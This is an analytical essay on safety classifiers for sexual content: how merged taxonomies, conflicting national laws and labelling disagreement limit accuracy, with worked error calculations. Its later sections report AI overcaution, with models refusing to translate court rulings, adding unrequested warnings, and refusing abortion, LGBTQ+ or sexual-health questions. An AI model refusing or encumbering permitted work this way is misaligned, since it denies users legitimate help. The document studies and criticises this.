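da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, built a merge into the classifier itself. They wanted models small enough to run without a graphics processor. They collected roughly 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, had Llama Guard 3 label them, and trained the small models to reproduce the labels. To simplify the task, they reduced AILuminate's twelve hazards to seven categories. Sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and adult sexual content became one category, "sexual content".

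They merged some hazards because the models could detect them in similar ways, and others because there was too little public training data. Child sexual exploitation was in the second group, so the legal distinction with the most serious consequences disappeared partly because few people can or should publish examples of such exploitation.

To compare results with AILuminate, the researchers expand each merged category back into all the hazards it contains, a conversion they call "lossy but consistent". An erotic story about two adults would receive the codes for sex crimes and child exploitation. The paper specifies that CSAM should always receive maximum severity, but the classifier gives the merged category a single score, which can't be used to identify CSAM.

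The merged category can also hide a serious failure. The main test set has 300 prompts in this category, apparently 100 from each of the original three hazards. A classifier that caught all 200 prompts about adult sexual content and sex crimes, missed all 100 about child exploitation and raised no false alarms would have 67% recall and 100% precision, giving an F1 of 80. It would outscore the best of the five models with published category scores, which reached 76.2, despite detecting none of the child exploitation prompts.

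da Cruz Filho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well their converted labels match independent human judgment. They argue that a systematic mistake in the conversion would affect all the models alike and leave their ranking unchanged. That may be true for a mistake that hurts every model equally, but models trained on the merged labels could also benefit from a mistake that they had learned to repeat.

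Merging can create conflicts even when two datasets define a category identically, because they may label different things. Berlin and Swanda point out that BeaverTails labels a prompt and its answer together, while Llama Guard applies its taxonomy to each separately. If a user asks for something forbidden and the chatbot refuses, the prompt is harmful, but the prompt and answer together may be safe. Pooling the two kinds of label would teach a classifier that the same prompt is both harmful and safe. Berlin and Swanda avoid this by labeling the user's intent separately from the content that appeared.

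### Explicitness or consent

*Shieldstral* shows that two taxonomies can divide the same material by different criteria. For training, its developers combined eleven existing taxonomies into one with 73 narrow categories. Three of these covered adult sexual material: "sexual content", "sexual explicit" and "sex crimes". The separate test taxonomy has "pornography", "erotic content", "sexual assault" and "sexual harassment". The developers describe the training categories as merged by explicitness and the test categories as split by consent.

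A crosswalk can't convert one into the other. A story labelled "sexual explicit" might describe consensual sex or a rape, and someone has to reread it to tell which test category it belongs to. Conversely, "sexual assault" covers both a graphic account and a court report that mentions the offence in one sentence.

Of the laws described earlier, Japan's obscenity law depends on what a work shows, while France's sexual assault law depends on whether the people involved consented. A dataset that records only one of these facts can support a classifier for only one of the laws. Recording both separately would take more work, but a developer could then combine them differently for each jurisdiction.

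The test taxonomy also uses criteria other than consent. Pornography presumably differs from erotic content in explicitness, and the categories for children depend on age. All six categories belong to a branch called "sexual abuse", which therefore includes erotic writing about consenting adults. An operator who reported statistics for the whole branch, or suspended users because their texts fell within it, would be treating lawful fiction as abuse. "Child abuse" is in a different branch, "health harm", next to child endangerment. A text about the sexual abuse of a child could plausibly fit either branch, although the developers intended each text to have exactly one narrow category.

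Shieldstral's training method preserves some of what an ordinary merge loses. The developers turned each label into the answer to a written question, so a text can be a "yes" for one category and a "no" for another without contradiction. They also wrote separate instructions for each source dataset, some strict and some lenient. They then had a language model check the labels and removed examples where its answer differed. This catches plain mistakes, but it may also remove examples labelled correctly under a dataset's unusual definition, which would replace several definitions of sexual content with the one the model applies.

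*ShieldGemma 2*, an image classifier, shows how narrower wording can reduce the number of images labelled as violations. Its policy forbids "explicit or graphic sexual acts" and gives pornography, erotic nudity and depictions of rape as examples. It does not mention age or law, and it treats consensual pornography and a depiction of rape as the same violation. The developers relabelled test images from UnsafeBench, an older dataset with a broad category called "sexual", keeping only the 603 whose original categories were close to their own policies. The number of violations fell considerably across the three policies, though the paper gives no separate count for sexual images.

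The classifier's instructions require it to follow the policy's specific language without "any interpretation outside" it. That is difficult with "erotic nudity", because the policy does not explain what makes nudity erotic. LlavaGuard, an older image classifier, has separate categories for nudity and sexual content, so an operator can at least treat the two differently.

### Relabelling nine datasets

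If converting old labels loses information, a developer can have people or models relabel everything. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, did this for GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets. They aligned the old categories into 19, then merged those that often occurred together, leaving 15. Because converting the old labels directly would have introduced mismatches, they assigned new ones in two steps.

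Three language models from different companies independently labeled each conversation as safe or unsafe, along with any categories it violated. Mo and colleagues accepted the labels only if all three models matched on both safety and categories, which happened for 20,133 conversations. Human annotators labeled the other 12,327, or 38%, using definitions and examples from the original datasets.

In the resulting dataset, 35% of the unsafe conversations have more than one label. This solves part of the problem in LionGuard 2's crosswalk, because a sexual text about a child can count as both "sexually explicit and adult content" and "child abuse". Having both labels is still a little ambiguous, since a long conversation could contain adult sexual content in one place and violence against a child in another.

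The 15 categories also include none for sexual crimes against adults or for intimate image abuse, and harassment is grouped with hate speech and discrimination. An annotator could put a request for help with sexual assault under physical harm, "non-violent unethical behavior" or sexual content, and the category names don't make clear which is correct. Rereading every text can't restore distinctions that the new taxonomy lacks.

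Material on children is also scarce. Only 70 conversations have "child abuse" as their sole label, compared with 556 for sexually explicit content. Some conversations with several labels will also include child abuse, but Mo and colleagues do not publish a breakdown.

The taxonomy also determined the design of their own guard system, which has five specialised models and a router that chooses which ones examine a conversation. The physical-harm model covers "child abuse", self-harm and animal abuse, while the social-risk model covers sexually explicit content, hate speech and political controversy. The system can fully label a sexual text about a child only if the router sends it to both models. If the router chooses only the social-risk model, the system labels the text as ordinary adult content.

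Twenty to thirty annotators from several regions worked on the disputed conversations, and Mo and colleagues present this as a way to get culturally balanced judgments. It may prevent one country's assumptions from dominating. But each conversation gets a single set of labels, so future users can't tell whether annotators from different regions disagreed. A balanced label for a borderline sexual text may also be one that no country's law supports.

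Existing guard models had trouble with the new categories. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 scored 69.9 on GuardZoo at separating safe from unsafe conversations, but averaged only 3.9 at identifying the right category. Training on GuardZoo's labels raised its category score to 68.8, so most of the original failure was probably due to the unfamiliar taxonomy rather than an inability to recognise the harm.

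### How much disagreement comes from the wording

Berlin and Swanda's experiment from May 2026 is good evidence that differences between national laws don't cause all of these conflicts. It compared six definitions from OpenAI, Llama Guard 3, AILuminate, Nvidia's Aegis and Cisco itself, which supplied a short version and a long one. All the organisations behind them are based in the United States, yet the labels for non-violent crime disagreed on at least a fifth of the conversations.

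Much of the disagreement may come from a few unanswered questions, such as whether piracy counts as non-violent crime. The 392 conversations come from a public safety test called HarmBench, and about 100 of them are similar to a request for a free copy of a copyrighted film. Two definitions that differ only on piracy would therefore disagree on about a quarter of the test. An explicit answer did not always help. Cisco's long definition lists piracy, but three of the four human annotators did not flag the film request.

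The much lower disagreement figure for hate speech, 3 to 20 per 1,000, is weak evidence that the definitions agree, because HarmBench has no hate speech category and probably contains little of it. Two definitions that each flagged 10 conversations in 1,000, with none in common, would disagree on only 20.

Berlin and Swanda then tested whether a longer definition helps different models agree. They used real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and gave each model either a one-paragraph definition or a much longer document with exceptions, worked examples and rulings on difficult cases. The harassment document has more than 300 lines. The table shows how often, per 1,000 conversations, two OpenAI models disagreed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about the user's intent.

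| Category | GPT-5.4, short definition | GPT-5.4, long definition | GPT-5.4 Nano, short definition | GPT-5.4 Nano, long definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 24.1 | 1.0 | 40.4 | 5.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 10.1 | 1.6 | 19.2 | 5.1 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 2.2 |

Disagreement fell in every case, though less for the small Nano model, which tended to react to harmful keywords and ignore the exceptions. The largest reduction was 57-fold, from 22.9 to 0.4, for another model's judgments on harassment. The exact multiple means little, because 0.4 is so small and some categories had very few positive examples. Cisco was also evaluating its own method and has not published the long definitions. The general result is still credible because it appears across several models and categories.

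A long, precise definition can still exclude conduct that its writers would have wanted to include. An early version of the harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures and missed 65% of the harassment in HarmBench. Many of the missed cases were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians, which the human annotators considered harassment.

The longer wording also left 191 disagreements among the three strongest models. In a sample that the researchers checked, most were real ambiguities. The models had cited different passages of the same document, and choosing between the passages depended on how suspicious the reader was of the user. Role-play involving real people was the largest group.

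The study did not test sexual content, but the same causes are likely to affect it. One unanswered question, such as whether sex education or erotic fiction belongs in the category, can change the labels of a whole group of texts. Human annotators in the study also tended to choose one category when several applied. With sexual material, a text involving child exploitation could therefore be labelled only "sexual".

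A stated age limit should be easier to apply, at least when the text gives the person's age. I expect a long definition to help less with words like "erotic", because more examples may only change which cases are uncertain.

### Telling vague wording from legal difference

Labels in datasets from two countries can differ because the labelling rules differ or because labellers apply the same rule inconsistently. A developer can estimate how much each cause contributes by having several labellers apply each country's rule to the same texts.

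Let *w* be the share of texts on which two labellers disagree when both use the same rule, and *d* the share on which they disagree when they use different rules. Let *L* be the share on which the rules really require different labels. If labellers are equally inconsistent on all texts and make their mistakes independently, then

*d* = *L*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *L*)*w*, which gives *L* = (*d* − *w*) / (1 − 2*w*).

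Suppose that labellers using the same rule disagree on 100 of 1,000 texts, and labellers using different rules disagree on 180. The formula gives *L* = 0.08 / 0.8 = 10%, so the rules require different labels for 100 texts. The labellers disagree on 90 of those, because on the other 10 a mistake makes their labels match. They also disagree on 90 of the 900 texts where the rules require the same label. Attributing all 180 disagreements to the law would overstate the legal difference by 80%.

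The assumptions are rough, because labellers make more mistakes on borderline texts, and language models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes as each other. Shared mistakes increase agreement between labellers, which makes a vague rule look clearer than it is. The estimate is still better than comparing two finished datasets, which gives *d* but not *w*.

GuardZoo suggests that *w* can be large. Its three models used the same taxonomy but did not fully agree on 38% of the conversations. That figure is not directly comparable with *w*, because it counts every conversation where any of the three models differed on any category. Still, none of the disagreements arose from giving the models different national rules.

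Better definitions can reduce *w*, and they make the remaining legal differences easier to find. For example, labellers applying Canada's definition of child pornography may consistently flag a written story that labellers applying Spain's consistently leave unflagged, because Spain's requires a visual representation. Both groups have applied their definitions correctly, so more detailed guidance would not resolve the disagreement.

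## What a single classifier learns from conflicting labels

If a developer puts the Canadian and Spanish labels into one training set without recording which law each labeller applied, the classifier can give only one answer for each written story. Where the two laws differ, that answer will be wrong for users in one of the countries. A short calculation gives the minimum rate of these errors, which better training cannot reduce.

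### The error floor

Let *w*ⱼ be the share of traffic that comes from jurisdiction *j* (unrelated to the disagreement rate *w* above). Let *y*ⱼ(*x*) be the correct label for item *x* there, which is 1 if the jurisdiction forbids the item and 0 if it allows it. Assume for now that every item has the same mix of users. A classifier that receives *x* but not *j* can at best learn how much of the traffic comes from places that forbid *x*:

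*p*(*x*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *y*ⱼ(*x*).

If the classifier flags *x*, it is wrong for the jurisdictions that allow *x*, which make up 1 − *p*(*x*) of the traffic. If it lets *x* through, it is wrong for the other *p*(*x*). Flagging at random doesn't help, because a classifier that flags *x* with probability *q* has an error rate of *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, a weighted average of the two rates, which can't be below the smaller one. The error rate on *x* is therefore at least min(*p*(*x*), 1 − *p*(*x*)). Averaging this minimum over all items gives the lower bound on the classifier's overall error rate.

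Statisticians call the lowest error rate any classifier can reach the Bayes error. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) give the same formula for it in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, with *p* as the probability that an item belongs to the positive class.

More training data only makes the estimate of *p*(*x*) more accurate. If the true share of "forbidden" labels for a type of item is 40%, a sample of ten labels might contain three or five of them, but with ten million the classifier will learn the true share. The input still doesn't specify the next item's jurisdiction, so letting that item through is still wrong 40% of the time.

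A larger model doesn't help either. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, compare a single classifier that can't see which group a person belongs to with separate classifiers for each group. They prove that if two groups have similar content but label it differently, neither more samples nor another type of model can close the gap between the two approaches. When the groups' content is identical, the single classifier's average loss is the smaller group's share multiplied by the rate of disagreement. If a jurisdiction supplies 30% of the traffic and disagrees with the rest on 10% of items, a single classifier will therefore get at least 3% of all items wrong by the labels of the group they came from.

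### A population of 1,000 items

In a hypothetical example with three jurisdictions, A has 40% of the traffic, B has 35% and C has 25%. They agree on 700 of 1,000 items and disagree on the other 300. The last two columns give the expected number of errors if each item reaches one user chosen at random.

| Items | Who forbids them | *p* | Errors if flagged | Errors if let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
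| 100 | A, B and C | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 600 | Nobody | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| 200 | A only | 0.40 | 120 | 80 |
| 100 | A and B | 0.75 | 25 | 75 |

The best single rule lets through the 200 items that only A forbids and flags the 100 that A and B forbid, which gives 80 + 25 = 105 expected errors. No classifier without access to the jurisdiction can exceed 89.5% accuracy here, even if it recognises every item perfectly.

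A developer could instead use the union rule, which flags anything that at least one jurisdiction forbids, or the intersection rule, which flags only what all of them forbid. The last three columns below show how many items each rule gets wrong for a user in each jurisdiction.

| Rule | Over-blocking | Missed harm | Total expected errors | Wrong in A | Wrong in B | Wrong in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
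| Best single rule | 25 | 80 | 105 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Union | 145 | 0 | 145 | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| Intersection | 0 | 155 | 155 | 300 | 100 | 0 |

The three laws differ only in strictness, so the union rule is A's law and the intersection rule is C's. B's law is the best single rule because it lies between the other two, even though A has more traffic. A classifier that follows B's law gives perfect results for users in B. In A it catches only half of what the law forbids, and in C half of what it flags is lawful, but the overall accuracy figure doesn't show either problem.

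A majority rule would also choose B's law here, but the result can depend on whether the developer counts jurisdictions or users. If A had 60% of the traffic, B 25% and C 15%, most jurisdictions would still allow the 200 items, but most users would live in A, which forbids those items. Counting jurisdictions would lead to 135 expected errors, and counting users to 95.

Minimising total errors can also leave one jurisdiction with most of them. Wang and colleagues therefore judge classifiers mainly by their performance for the worst-off group. In the original example, flagging all 100 items that A and B forbid, plus 50 of the 200 that only A forbids, would reduce the worst-off jurisdiction's errors from 200 to 150 and raise the expected total only from 105 to 115. But the service would have to choose those 50 arbitrarily from 200 items that A's law treats alike, which would be hard to explain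 to the people who posted them.

### When one error costs more than the other

These totals treat a missed item and a wrongly blocked one as equally bad. Let *r* be the cost of missing a forbidden item divided by the cost of blocking an allowed one. Letting *x* through then costs *rp* on average and flagging it costs 1 − *p*, so flagging is cheaper when

*r* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

For the 200 items that only A forbids, the turning point is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For the 100 that both A and B forbid, it is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The intersection rule has the lowest loss if *r* is below 1/3, B's law if *r* is between 1/3 and 1.5, and the union rule if *r* is above 1.5.

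The union rule looks easy to justify in this example only because the strictest jurisdiction has 40% of the traffic. If a jurisdiction with 1% of the traffic is the only one to forbid something, *r* has to exceed 99 to justify blocking it. The problem also grows with the number of jurisdictions. Suppose there are 20 with equal traffic, and each forbids ten items that the other 19 allow. The union rule blocks all 200 items and is wrong 190 times, while allowing them all would be wrong ten times.

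For child abuse material, a ratio of 100 or more is defensible, because missing an image of real abuse can let a record of a crime against a child spread, while a wrong block usually stops only one person's upload. At *r* = 100, the union rule does the least overall harm whenever the jurisdictions that forbid an item have at least 1% of the traffic.

But every jurisdiction already forbids images of real abuse. The union rule matters only for disputed material, such as drawings or pictures of adults who look young, and missing a drawing isn't obviously as harmful as missing an image of real abuse. The argument is strongest when a classifier can't reliably separate the two kinds of material. It may be unable to tell a 19-year-old who looks 16 from a 16-year-old, or a photorealistic AI image from a photograph, so a service that lets all the doubtful images through will miss some real abuse.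 The argument is much weaker for a cartoon or a written story, which nobody would mistake for a photograph.

Forbidden adult content may harm nobody, and the main consequence of missing it may be legal risk for the company. Russia, for example, bans what it calls propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations. Suppose a jurisdiction with a similar ban has 2% of the traffic and is the only one to forbid 500 posts about gay relationships. The union rule would prevent ten violations of that law and wrongly block the other 490 posts. It would be worth using only if a violation were at least 49 times as bad as a wrong block.

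A union rule is even harder to justify for sexual health advice, because a refusal can itself cause harm. Someone who can't get an answer about contraception or the symptoms of an infection may go without treatment, so *r* could easily be below 1. If it fell below 1/3 in the worked example, the service should flag only what all three jurisdictions forbid.

If a developer has merged the labels for child abuse material and sex education, both have to share one value of *r*.

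The consequences of a flag also depend on what the service does next. Sending an image to a reviewer is easy to undo, but reporting the uploader to the police is not. A service could reasonably use the union rule to decide what reviewers see and a narrower rule to decide what it reports.

### Training on the wrong mixture

So far, the classifier's training labels have come from A, B and C in the same proportions as its traffic. In real training sets, the mix depends more on where archives and labelling teams are. Suppose 70% of the labels come from A, 20% from B and 10% from C. The classifier then learns a score of 0.7 for the 200 items that only A forbids and 0.9 for the 100 that only A and B forbid. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it flags both groups, so it follows the union rule even though no one chose it.

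The developer might not notice the problem, because on a test set with the same mixture of labels the classifier makes only 200 × 0.3 + 100 × 0.1 = 70 errors per 1,000, compared with 145 in use. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general bound on the error of a classifier trained in one setting and used in another. The bound is the sum of the error in the original setting, the difference in content between the two settings, and the distance between their labelling rules. A low test error limits only the first of these terms.

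In this case the developer can fix the classifier by raising its threshold to 0.8. It then flags the 100 items but not the 200, and expected errors return to 105. To find that threshold, the developer needs either the traffic shares or a small labeled sample that matches them.

The repair fails if the training data has no labels from B. Suppose 55% of the labels come from A and 45% from C. A and C disagree in the same way about all 300 disputed items, so the classifier gives every one a score of 0.55. Any threshold then flags all of them, with 145 errors, or none, with 155. Following B's law would give 105 errors, but the classifier can't learn to do this because the labels don't distinguish the two groups of items.

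### Disagreements that a threshold can't settle

No single threshold can match the rules of two jurisdictions when each forbids something the other allows. Suppose jurisdiction D forbids 100 explicit adult videos and allows 100 sexualised drawings of minors, while jurisdiction E does the reverse. If D supplies 60% of the labels, the videos score 0.6 and the drawings score 0.4.

A threshold of 0.5 classifies every item correctly for D but gets all 200 wrong for E. Lowering it to 0.3 flags everything and raising it to 0.7 flags nothing, and either change leaves 100 errors for E. Separate scores for videos and drawings would let each jurisdiction use the one it needs.

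Existing guard models don't adapt well even when rules differ only in strictness. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with a strict, a moderate and a loose rule, where each looser rule forbids only part of what the stricter one forbids. Its motivating example is the difference between X, which permits properly labelled adult content made with consent, and Reddit communities that restrict sexual posts. The test covers seven types of risk in English, including sexual content.

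Ding and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each rule, but Qwen3Guard's F1 for judging prompts still fell from 83.0 under the strict rule to 67.1 under the loose one. They then trained their own model to predict a severity score from 0 to 100, using scores that a language model had assigned from written criteria. With tuned thresholds, its F1 was 84.0 under the strict rule and 78.3 under the loose one.

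The drop in Qwen3Guard's score exaggerates the problem. Half the test prompts are unsafe under the strict rule but only a quarter under the loose one, and F1 tends to fall when unsafe items are rarer. A classifier that caught 83% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 17% of safe ones under both rules would score 83 under the strict rule and 71 under the loose one. The 11-point gap between the two models under the loose rule is better evidence, because both classified the same prompts.

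Llama Guard 3 scored 66.7 under the strict rule, the same score a system would get by flagging every prompt. Its best threshold probably flagged almost everything. A score trained to separate "safe" from "unsafe" under one policy may contain little information about how severe an item is, so moving the threshold may do little to separate mild items from severe ones.

Research on offensive language has found both kinds of disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares the words that annotators highlighted as evidence when they labeled the same post differently. The overlap averaged 0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for annotators who chose the same label (0.568). This suggests that the annotators who disagreed noticed the same things but set different thresholds. Three models trained on such data predicted the majority label on about 70% of the disputed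 posts.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members of the groups that posts target with ratings from people outside those groups. Outsiders gave higher ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asians. No common threshold could fix both differences, because making a classifier stricter would bring it closer to one community's judgment and further from another's.

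### Does a jurisdiction have one label for each item?

The model assumes that everyone applying a jurisdiction's rule gives an item the same label. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) makes a similar assumption to separate real disagreement from mistakes. Its statistical method assigns one true label per item to each group of annotators and treats other answers from that group as noise.

They first tested their method on simulated labels, with 80% of annotators in one group and 20% in another. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting still recovered the larger group's labels but lost more of the smaller group's. Their method recovered most of both groups' labels, but it needs enough labels from each group. In one simulation, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group with 30% of the annotators, while a group with 10% needed more than 15 labels per item. A small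 jurisdiction may therefore have to recruit its own labellers, because a random international pool will contain too few people from that jurisdiction.

On real data, models trained with the method predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than models trained on majority votes, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, give a stronger reason for doubt. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the United States and added each person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation to a model that already learned individual labeling habits. Accuracy did not improve significantly, and assigning people to random groups worked just as well.

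People's backgrounds are a poor guide to how they will label a text, but a jurisdiction's law is a written rule rather than a demographic average. Labellers can learn it, and two people with different values can apply the same age limit. The objection is more serious for a word such as "obscene", which requires labellers to make a judgment about their community.

Country does seem to matter for such judgments. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate 4,554 English comments for offensiveness. Ratings varied considerably between regions, but also with individual moral values. The study can't be used to estimate the error floor, because the researchers deliberately chose many comments likely to divide people.

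Labellers disagree about sexual content even within one sample. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), labellers marked whether tweets contained adult content. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged 0.71 across languages and 0.53 across samples from English-speaking countries. Raw agreement was above 97% because most tweets plainly contained no adult content, and the disagreement was concentrated in the few that might have.

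The model can allow for disagreement within a jurisdiction if *y*ⱼ(*x*) becomes a probability. Suppose that A's rule is vague and its labellers forbid the 200 disputed items only 80% of the time. Then *p* is 0.32, and the best single rule makes 64 errors on them instead of 80. A classifier given the user's jurisdiction would still make 16 errors, because A's own labellers disagree. Knowing the jurisdiction would therefore prevent 48 errors instead of 80, and preventing the other 16 would require a clearer rule in A.

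### Measuring the floor

A developer can estimate the floor by collecting several labels for each item, taking the smaller of the "forbidden" and "allowed" shares, and averaging across items. The labellers have to represent jurisdictions in proportion to traffic, and each item needs enough labels, because too few make the estimate too low. With one label per item, the estimate is always zero. With three random labels per item, the estimate in the worked example would average about 67 errors, compared with the true 105.

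*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that too few labels make this estimate too low on average, and that the bias shrinks as labels are added. Labelling mistakes can make the estimate too high. If each labeller got 10% of items wrong, the estimate in the worked example would be 184 errors even with unlimited labels, and 70 of those errors would come from items on which the three laws agree.

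Ushio and colleagues describe a real case of such inflation. People had labelled shrunken images from a well-known collection of small photographs, and the images were hard to make out. The lowest possible error estimated from their labels was higher than the error rate a model had already achieved.

### Traffic that differs between items

The other doubtful assumption is that every item has the same mix of users. Suppose people in A make up 90% of those who post or see the 200 items that only A forbids. Then *p* for those items rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the best rule flags them, and expected errors on them fall from 80 to 20. Wang and colleagues prove that the floor disappears if two groups' content never overlaps, because a classifier can then infer the group from the content.

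The language of a text can help a classifier infer which jurisdiction's rules apply. Most users writing Polish are probably in Poland, so a classifier could learn something close to Polish rules for Polish text. English and Spanish are much less informative because so many jurisdictions share them, and a photograph may contain no clue. A classifier that relies on language would also apply Poland's rules to a Polish speaker in Germany. Telling the classifier which rule applies avoids the guesswork.

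A developer may not need a separate classifier for every country. In *Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions*, Deng and Qiao (2024) find that when many groups' rules fall into a few clusters, the largest part of the data requirement grows roughly with the number of clusters, not the number of groups. In the worked example, using one classifier for A and another for both B and C would reduce expected errors from 105 to 25.

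Finding the clusters from labels alone can be computationally very hard. Deng and Qiao give an efficient method for groups that have the same distribution of content. Lawyers could also sort many jurisdictions by reading their statutes.

### When the labels are comparisons

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects those choices but isn't an input to the model. An annotator's jurisdiction is usually hidden context.

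Standard preference training provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. This can overrule a majority. Suppose a question about sex can receive a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal. Annotators in some jurisdictions, who make up 60% of the total, rank the options in that order. The other 40% prefer the partial answer, then the refusal, then the full answer. The partial answer gets the highest Borda score, even though most annotators prefer the full answer.

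The full answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative, so its average is 60%. The partial answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the full answer and 100% with the refusal, so its average is 70%. Training therefore favours the partial answer everywhere, although most annotators prefer the full one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the same averaging can erase a minority's preferences in other cases.

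Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model labels for which criterion each had used. The predicted ranges were wider where the two criteria conflicted. A similar method might identify answers on which jurisdictions disagree, but the developer would still need to know where the user is to choose which jurisdiction's standard to apply.

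## How refusal training carries one country's rules into others

Refusal data, the examples that teach a chatbot when to decline a request, rarely include the user's country. The chatbot therefore learns one boundary and applies it in every country, including those where the law sets a different one.

### Writing both sides of the boundary

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) documents the process in unusual detail. HaloGuard is a guard model from Astroware AI that checks prompts. Refusal data for a chatbot can have the same structure, except that each prompt is paired with a refusal or an answer instead of a label.

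The developers began with a taxonomy of 46 policies, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on harmless ones, which they divided into 2,940 subcategories. Three of the harmful policies concern sex: CSAM, non-consensual sexual content and sexual content in general. Language models then generated prompts for the subcategories, which fall into three groups.

| Bucket | Contents | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
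| Harmful | Requests to block | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless-boundary | Acceptable requests that resemble a harmful one | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Shared-harmless | Everyday requests, including health and legal questions | 216,137 | 17.2% |

The middle bucket does the most to set the boundary. For each harmful subcategory, the developers create a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose. They might pair a request for help with arson with a question about how investigators detect accelerants. Because "accelerant" can appear in both, the model can't rely on that word and has to learn to recognize what the person wants. A chatbot trained on the same pair would refuse the first request and answer the second.

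Whoever designs the pairs decides which purposes count as legitimate. HaloGuard's twins use nine purposes, including legal, historical, journalistic and clinical ones, and are written from the standpoint of a scholar or a defender. "It is lawful where I live" is not one of the nine. A teenager asking whether their own relationship is legal isn't writing as a scholar, although the everyday category may cover some such questions.

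CSAM also belongs to HaloGuard's strictest tier, which allows only a narrow range of harmless examples that resemble the prohibited content. That is sensible for requests for abuse material, but questions about teenagers' contraception, the age of consent and childhood abuse use some of the same words. A model that has seen few harmless examples of these questions is more likely to flag them.

The developers wrote the prompts in English, had other models translate the basic pairs into 46 languages, and kept the English labels. An earlier version translated only the harmful prompts, so the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with high confidence. Translating both sides of each pair addressed that error, but the translated pairs kept the English version's boundary between harmful and harmless.

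### Refusal rates on four topics

Researchers have measured refusals by language or country for only some of the topics where a misplaced boundary could do the most damage.

If refusal data labels every sexual question involving someone under 18 as dangerous, a chatbot trained on it will deny contraception advice to a 15-year-old in Austria, where the age of consent is 14. Refusals of medical questions in general are now rare. In *HealMed* (2026), a test in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions, with most of the refusals in Zulu and Swahili. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, or about two in 3,600. These rates are for medicine as a whole. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) covers sexual health questions in Nepali, but there seems to be no published comparison of refusals of such questions across several countries.

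One state's abortion politics may also have affected chatbot users elsewhere. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked chatbots to reproduce Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the model. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill exposing people who mail the drugs to lawsuits. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but if there was one, the Texas bill kept users in countries such as France from getting those passages through GPT-5.

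No one seems to have published data by language or country on how often chatbots refuse questions about age-of-consent law. This data would be worth collecting because such questions have to mention sex and minors together, and a chatbot that refuses because of that combination will turn away people who are trying to obey the law.

**Abuse reporting** has no direct measurements either, but a study of court documents comes close. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on translating or summarising 100 passages from Swiss criminal rulings, 89 of them about sexual offences or minors. Two of the models refused regularly, and the table shows how often they refused to translate.

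| Translation into | Llama 3.3 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| French | 13.6% | 8.2% |
| English | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| Italian | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| German | 1.9% | 6.6% |

All the passages came from one court applying one criminal code, so differences in law can't explain why Llama refused French translations about seven times as often as German ones. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training that covers languages unevenly. Refusal rates also don't capture every way a model can interfere with a translation. Gemma 4 almost never refused, but it added a warning to 41% of its English translations, and a court clerk would have to remove those warnings.

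Explaining the professional setting may not reduce refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused harmless requests more often when the prompt invoked legal authority. In the Swiss study, however, a one-sentence mention of the court made Llama refuse less often.

LGBT information is a harder case because some governments want it withheld. A chatbot trained on refusal data written for Russia's ban would refuse to help a German teenager find a support group. A chatbot trained on data written for Germany would answer the same question in Russia, where the answer might be illegal.

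In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions about social attitudes in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Of the sensitive topics, which included domestic violence and religious tolerance, the models most often refused questions about LGBTQ+ people (42%). These questions were about opinions, so models may refuse people seeking advice at a different rate. But the researchers do link refusals to training. One model refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after an early stage of training and 35.7% after the last, while the answers it did give became slightly more accurate.

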